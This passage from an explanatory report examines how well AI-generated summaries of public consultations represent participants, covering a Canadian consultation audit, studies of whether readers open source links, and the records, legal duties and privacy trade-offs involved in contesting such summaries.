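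Verdicts on individuals are less reliable than comparisons between clusters. When the audit used two other embedding models, the same clusters came out worst, and the models agreed with the original on 86 to 91 per cent of participants. But two models that each flag 16 per cent of people will agree about most of the others anyway. At those rates, only about 57 to 72 per cent of the people flagged by one model would also be flagged by the other. If an official used the score to tell particular people that the summary had left them out, the answer would often depend on which embedding model was used.

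Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 scored below the threshold on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that exclusion depends partly on how people write. Another possible explanation is that people who distrust AI say so whatever the question.

### Thirty phrases against 2,270

The comparison of keyphrases appears to show that the government used the public's vocabulary but discarded its ideas. About four in five of the keyphrases in the summaries also appeared in the responses, but fewer than one in five of the participants' keyphrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan describes this asymmetry as "inconsistent with good-faith compression".

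The asymmetry arises because the software extracted only 30 keyphrases from each summary but about 2,270 from the responses on each topic. If each of the 30 matched a different phrase from participants, 100 per cent of the summary's phrases would have a match, but only 1.3 per cent of the participants' phrases would. The actual figures for participants' phrases, 13.2 and 18.2 per cent, are higher because one summary phrase could match several similar phrases from participants. Even an honest six-sentence summary could not have come close to matching most of the participants' phrases.

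The high figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because "transparency" and "AI literacy" appear in nearly everything written about AI policy. A model or a civil servant could have put these terms in the summary without reading any responses, and the terms would still have matched.

### What the official sentences include

The best way to test the audit's main conclusion is to compare the twelve sentences with the audit's description of the critics. The cluster that criticised educational technology objected to data exploitation, companies taking control of the technology, and AI displacing traditional teaching. The official passage on education lists "job displacement, environmental harm and cognitive dependency" as concerns. It doesn't mention data exploitation or company control, and it assumes that schools will teach AI.

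Another part of the audit supports this reading. It used a model to check how the education summary handled disagreements between clusters, and this check showed that the summary gave the case for workforce skills but not the critique of educational technology. This is the audit's most convincing result because anyone can confirm it without a similarity score.

The omission on trust is more subtle. ISED did include scepticism in its last sentence, which says that many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI, demanding strict regulation". But the worst-covered cluster doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account, and a demand for strict regulation assumes that somebody can. If the summary includes these people at all, it presents them as wanting more oversight.

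The audit labels this sentence "inferred", meaning that participants hadn't directly said it. But of the six sentences on trust, it was the second most similar to participants' responses. A model assigned the label, which seems to be wrong.

The audit also covers only a small part of the report, so a critic whose view is missing from the six sentences on education might be represented elsewhere. Under "Overall Considerations", ISED describes stakeholders as divided between optimism and scepticism and summarises the critics' warnings about ethical, environmental and social harm. In the passage on investment, it writes that "skepticism runs deep". Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) also reported that the results showed deep scepticism of the technology.

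More of the criticism disappeared when ISED condensed the report for the web. The department's page about the consultation, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, has three bullet points on safe AI and public trust. They call for transparency and oversight, action on risks such as bias and job loss, and enforcement and AI literacy. The page omits the report's sentence about strong scepticism. Its three points on education include integrating AI into education systems but no longer mention any concerns. Someone who read only this page could reasonably think that Canadians broadly agreed on how to proceed.

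None of these versions gives the number of people on each side. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* describes a keyword count of the submissions, which found a divided public. Such a count can miss people who use unexpected words, but it gives a rough idea of how common each subject was. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted its own classification, a spokesperson for the minister pointed to the public summary and the data file.

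### People missing from the audit

Preparing the data for a coverage audit can exclude some participants. Mahajan removed responses of fewer than five words, 91 on each topic, because incomplete or one-word answers seldom express a view. This rule would also have removed B's "later buses please". Mahajan also removed responses in French, 71 on education and 83 on trust. These numbers are small, but French speakers' representation is especially important to check in a Canadian audit.

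A comparison between responses and a summary also can't cover people who didn't respond. The consultation ran for 30 days. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and wonders how many more submissions a longer deadline would have brought.

### Asking people whether a summary represents them

Instead of comparing texts, researchers can ask people how well a summary represents them. DeliberationBank, the dataset from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, includes 4,500 people's ratings of summaries of other people's opinions on ten questions. The researchers used 3,600 of those ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that reads one person's opinion and a summary and predicts how well that person would say the summary represents them. They then used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18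 language models from 2025 and earlier.

To find out whether summaries serve minorities worse, they collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed the participant's life. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who answered "yes" counted as the minority, and everyone else, including people who weren't sure, counted as the majority.

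All the models' summaries represented the minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. One point on the human judges' five-point scale equals 0.125 on this scale, so the gaps are roughly two-thirds and one-sixth of a point. The larger gap is substantial, since the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

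The researchers think the gap was wider for tariffs because fewer people answering that question said they were in the minority, which made their views easier to overlook. That is plausible, but comparing two questions can't establish it, especially since one offered two sides to choose from and the other was open-ended.

People can also be mistaken about whether they are in a minority. D might assume that the whole town supports the closure when most residents dislike it but haven't written in. The revised paper distinguishes two types of minority view and finds that they barely overlap. An organiser who checks that a summary is fair to "minorities" should say which type they mean, because a summary could cover one well and the other poorly.

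The predictions are rough. DeliberationJudge's scores for representation had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. General-purpose models did worse, never exceeding 0.4 on any of the qualities they rated, so asking a chatbot whether a summary represents D isn't a reliable check. Some of the error may be unavoidable, since people disagree about these qualities. Only one person made each judgement, so there is no measure of how closely two people would have agreed.

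On two questions that were not in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible working, DeliberationJudge's correlation fell to 0.20. The minority gaps were measured on questions about tariffs and AI, which were among the ten it was trained on, so they reflect its better performance. A council that used it to assess a summary of views about a high street should expect a correlation closer to 0.20. The council would do better to ask a sample of participants, including some who objected to the plan, to assess the summary themselves.

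In the study, scores improved as the number of opinions in the input rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off up to 300. The researchers see the levelling off as a failure to use the extra material. But it is also encouraging for larger consultations, because the average participant's score didn't fall when the number of participants tripled. Whether that holds for 10,000 people is unknown.

A summary could also leave out D's view because D wrote late, if models gave more weight to comments at the start of a list. The paper's introduction still includes order bias among its findings, but an appendix to the latest version reports no effect of order. An organiser who suspects order bias can run the tool several more times, shuffling the comments before each run, to see whether D's place in the list affects D's chance of a mention.

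## Using links to check or contest a summary

A councillor might click on a link in the council's report to check whether a sentence is safe to repeat in a meeting. D would click on it to look for any sign that someone took notice of the complaint about deliveries. If D then complains formally, an officer has to decide whether the tool or the council did something wrong.

Links help the councillor most, because comparing a sentence with a comment takes seconds. They don't help D, who has no link. The officer can use them to see which comments to look up, but needs the files behind the report to find out what happened to D's comment.

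### Do readers open the links?

Most of the evidence on whether people check links comes from chatbots and search engines, where they seldom do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. They saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. They checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 per cent, even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check.

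Citations still raised trust in the answers, even when they were random ones taken from other people's questions, although relevant citations raised it more. Five citations were no more convincing than one. The researchers had chosen the relevant citations by putting each finished answer into a search engine and taking the top results, so the chatbot hadn't used them to write the answers.

Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. Reference links made people trust AI search results more, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or invented. Random links may have done worse in the smaller experiment because a web address on the wrong subject looks odd, whereas an invented one can look fine until someone clicks it. A wrong link in a consultation report would probably look fine too, since it would lead to a real comment about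 the same street.

People may not click source links even when their task is to check accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots but did not mention the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25 per cent for every chatbot, and the students were mostly satisfied with the answers.

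Residents may take more interest in their neighbours' comments than in a chatbot's sources. In *Voice to Vision*, Hughes, Overney and colleagues (2025) describe a website they built for a neighbourhood plan in a large American city. The site let anyone browse about 3,000 comments, and some 70 per cent of users looked at individual ones. But the analysis covered only 84 browser sessions over about two months, possibly including a few by the researchers, in an area with more than 250,000 residents.

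### Making links easier to use

Better design can get people to open more sources. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, tested an interface that reveals the evidence for an AI answer in stages. Clicking a sentence splits it into separate claims. Clicking a claim shows excerpts from the cited scientific papers, coloured by whether they support or contradict it, and clicking an excerpt opens the paper at that passage. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can sometimes open passages from that paper too.

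Twenty people took part, nearly all of them master's or doctoral students. Each revised one AI-written paragraph using the staged links and another using ordinary citations and two commercial AI reading tools. They were asked to correct the text and add detail, as if preparing it for a colleague.

| | Staged links | Ordinary citations and AI reading tools |
|---|---|---|
| Papers opened, on average | 4.47 | 1.29 |
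| Median time per visit to a paper | 103 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Facts added, on average | 4.40 | 3.25 |
| Average grade for the revised text, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 2.35 |
| Participants who added something false | 0 | 5 |

The grades in the table come from an outside expert who didn't know which tool each person had used. The staged links did better even though the software often chose poor evidence. Only 21 of the 40 excerpts the researchers checked were relevant to the claims they accompanied.

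This is good evidence that people will read sources if the right passage is a click or two away, but weaker evidence that they will find mistakes. Participants made only five corrections. All five were made with the staged links, but that is too few to rule out chance. Only two people used the filter for direct contradictions. Participants had also been told to improve the text, whereas a councillor reading a report has not.

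The contradicting excerpts could be especially useful in a consultation. The page could show comments from people who oppose a closure next to a sentence such as "Residents support the closure". Readers would then see D's objection even though it had not influenced the sentence.

Designers also have to decide what a link opens. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw a language model's explanation.

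| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Details accepted as true | 72% | 65% | 87% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the explanations clearly missed more errors. They accepted 87 per cent of the details when only about 70 per cent were true. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each detail, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. For details that summarised several parts of an article, people given the whole text did better than those given the explanation.

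A consultation page should open with the participant's own words and link to the whole comment. A model's explanation of why the quote supports the summary sentence could easily make the check worse.

### Feeling represented

An organiser can ask participants whether they recognise their views in the summary, instead of giving each of them a link. In Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, over 90 per cent of We the People participants felt the summary represented their opinions. Jigsaw doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. Even a perfect survey would measure agreement with the summary rather than influence on it. A resident who wants later buses but never heard about the high street consultation would feel just as well represented by the council's report as B does.

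Organisers could learn more by showing the summary to similar people who took no part. If 88 per cent of these people also felt represented, the 90 per cent among participants would mostly reflect widely shared opinions or vague wording. If only half did, the participants' input had probably brought the summary closer to their views, although people may also rate a report more favourably when they helped with it. We the People aimed for a cross-section of the country, so a second sample would be fairly easy to draw. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used only outside raters and had no matching group of participants for comparison.

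Some researchers survey participants directly about their influence. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in which participants felt, most of the time, that they had influenced the final outcome. They may well have been right, but they saw only the outcome that included their input and had to imagine the one without it.

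Being listened to can also be satisfying in itself. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), being interviewed made some participants feel heard. Those who could neither express themselves nor see how others had voted found the process hollow. Organisers have good reason to offer interviews, but a participant can leave one feeling heard before anyone has written the report.

### Letting participants check for themselves

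The interviewees in Michigan could correct the claims made from their own words, but someone whose comment the tool drew no claims from would have nothing to review. To reach D, the organiser would have to write to everyone who took part.

Reviewing a draft can also produce unusually clear evidence of influence. Suppose D reads the council's draft, asks for a sentence about deliveries and gets one. Comparing the draft with the published version shows the effect of D's request, so nobody has to run the tool again. Chwalisz and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for assemblies, in which a facilitator reviews the model's first summary and the group then revises it together.

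In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) wants participants to see how a tool categorised their input and to be able to flag mistakes. Providing this should take little extra work, because most tools already store the category.

Hughes and colleagues' website also labelled each comment "cited" or "uncited", depending on whether planners had connected it to a finding, goal or recommendation. It gave a reason for each uncited comment, such as too little context or a subject outside the plan's scope. A label like "Not used: nobody else mentioned deliveries" would help D more than most links, because D could dispute the reason.

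The "cited" label is less informative. Planners could edit the connections, and most of the public meetings and surveys were over before the researchers built the system, so a planner could have matched a comment to a recommendation that already existed. One planner didn't want a tool so rigid that "every recommendation has to be tied to an insight". The objection is reasonable, because staff who must cite a comment for every decision will find one even for decisions they made on other grounds, which would be post-rationalisation by people instead of a model.

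Mahajan's Co-creation Provenance Lab is an open-source tool based on the Canadian audit. An organiser uploads the responses and the summary, and can then export "provenance certificates" and "participant verification pages", on which individuals can check whether the summary represents their submission. The organiser can also see which groups score badly and how the scores change between drafts.

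The word "provenance" is too strong here. Mahajan describes the framework as measuring the "chain of custody" from submission to summary, but a chain of custody records every hand-over, and the Lab works only from the texts at the two ends. If a faulty upload had lost B's comment before the council's tool ran, B's verification page would probably still show good coverage, because A and C had asked for the same thing. The certificate would be accurate about coverage but would not show that B's comment had been lost.

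The redrafting feature is more promising. If an organiser adds a sentence about deliveries because D scored badly, D's comment has influenced the report, and comparing the two drafts shows how.

### Two complaints

Suppose the council had also published the sentence "E opposes the closure because of disabled parking", with a link to E's comment. E complains, and the officer follows the link and finds that E would oppose the closure only if it removed the disabled bays. The officer can correct the sentence without knowing anything about the model, and any other reader could have found the mistake by following the link.

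Published links won't settle every complaint of this kind. The officer may need the full comment or the recording, and a dispute about tone may have no clear answer even then.

D complains, "My comment was ignored." The published page can't settle this, because the page would look the same whether the tool never received the comment, dropped it at some step, or processed it in full without any effect on the report.

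The officer needs different records for the two complaints:

| Record | "This sentence misstates me" | "My comment was ignored" |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | Usually enough to decide | Whether the comment arrived |
| Extracted claims and quotes | Where the mistake began | Whether the model took anything from the comment |
| Discarded claims | Seldom needed | Whether the tool dropped the point, and under what rule |
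| Merges | Needed if the sentence combines several people's views | Whether the point survives inside a broader claim |
| Prompts and settings | Useful for preventing a repeat | What the model had to look for, and how to run the tool again |
| Model version | Useful for preventing a repeat | Needed to run the tool again |
| Repeated runs, with and without the comment | Not needed | Whether the comment changed the likely result |

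D would need only the first three records, which would show that the comment arrived, that the tool made a claim about deliveries, and that the two-comment rule removed that claim. The officer could then tell D that the tool had processed the comment, and D could argue about the rule. Only a complainant who wants to know whether taking part made a difference needs the last row. The removal test described earlier could take 188 runs for one comment.

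The organiser has to save these records while the tool is running. Software may overwrite separate claims when it merges them, and if a company withdraws a model before anyone complains, nobody can repeat the runs. Weinberg suggests that organisers work with independent auditors to produce "auditable records of how citizen input was weighted or discarded".

If a tool asks the model for its reasons, as Consult does when it assigns topics, those reasons are worth saving too, though they aren't proof of why the model classified a comment as it did.

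### What public bodies owe respondents

The law doesn't generally guarantee that a response will influence the decision. In the UK, a public body that consults must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. The UK Supreme Court endorsed this rule in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), along with rules on consulting early, explaining the proposal and allowing enough time. A council that gives D's objection proper thought and rejects it has met this duty, even if a removal test would show that the objection changed nothing.

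Decision-makers don't have to read every response themselves. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal in England accepted that ministers can rely on what officials tell them, as long as it leaves out nothing that the law requires them to consider. A summary that meets this condition can therefore be enough.

When US federal agencies make regulations, they have a more specific duty to "consider and respond to significant comments", as the Supreme Court put it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Whether a comment is significant depends on the point it raises, particularly whether that point could justify changing the rule. One person can raise such a point even when a thousand identical emails don't. This duty doesn't extend to every survey or local consultation.

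A source link would be modest evidence that a UK body had met its duty. If councillors read a report with a link to E's comment before they voted, the link helps show that E's point was in front of them. It doesn't show that they gave it any thought, and a link added after the vote shows even less. The missing link to B's comment is not evidence of a breach, because the councillors could consider B's request by reading A's.

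D has a better case, because the two-comment rule removed the only objection about deliveries, and councillors who read only the report never saw it. If they had to consider access for deliveries, the discarded claim would be important evidence, and no published link would lead to it.

For an American agency, the evidence is the written response. A link from that response to D's comment would make the comment easier to find, but the agency would still have to answer it. Agencies should be careful with tools that rank points by frequency, because these could put the comment that most needs an answer at the bottom of the list.

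### The privacy cost of a traceable quote

"I finish at the hospital at eleven and the last bus has gone by then" is a good quote because it is specific, but that detail might also let A's colleagues recognise it. Removing A's name wouldn't help much. If the page also showed that the same participant had written about a particular school and side street, a stranger might be able to identify A.

Some comments are more sensitive than A's. E's worry about parking might reveal a disability, and many consultations ask for political opinions. UK and EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and political opinions. Recordings add to the risk because neighbours can recognise a voice. Hughes and colleagues' website let visitors play 439 recorded comments, since hearing a person speak can make feedback feel more human. Adding details about the speakers would help readers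 judge whose views they were reading, but one of the planners warned of an "ugly undercurrent of weeding out people's voices".

Organisers can reduce these risks, usually by making the links a little less useful:

| Remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Ask permission to publish exact words | Some people will refuse, so the published quotes may be less typical |
| Replace identifying details with a visible gap | Readers can't check the missing words |
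| Publish a paraphrase | Readers can't check the quote at all |
| Use a different ID for each topic | Readers can't tell when one person wrote several comments |
| Show only the number of people who made a point | Readers have to trust the count |

The public page can leave out some details if participants and officers can see them privately. The council could give A a private code that opens A's own comment, the claims made from it and any reasons for leaving something out. Officers handling a complaint could see the full records in confidence. The public page could then show "the last bus has gone by then" without mentioning the hospital.

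The council would still have to decide how long to keep the full records. UK and EU law doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, but if the council deleted everything when it published the report, it couldn't answer D's complaint. The council could set a deadline for complaints, tell participants about it when they submit their comments, and delete the identifiable records once the deadline has passed and any open complaints are settled.
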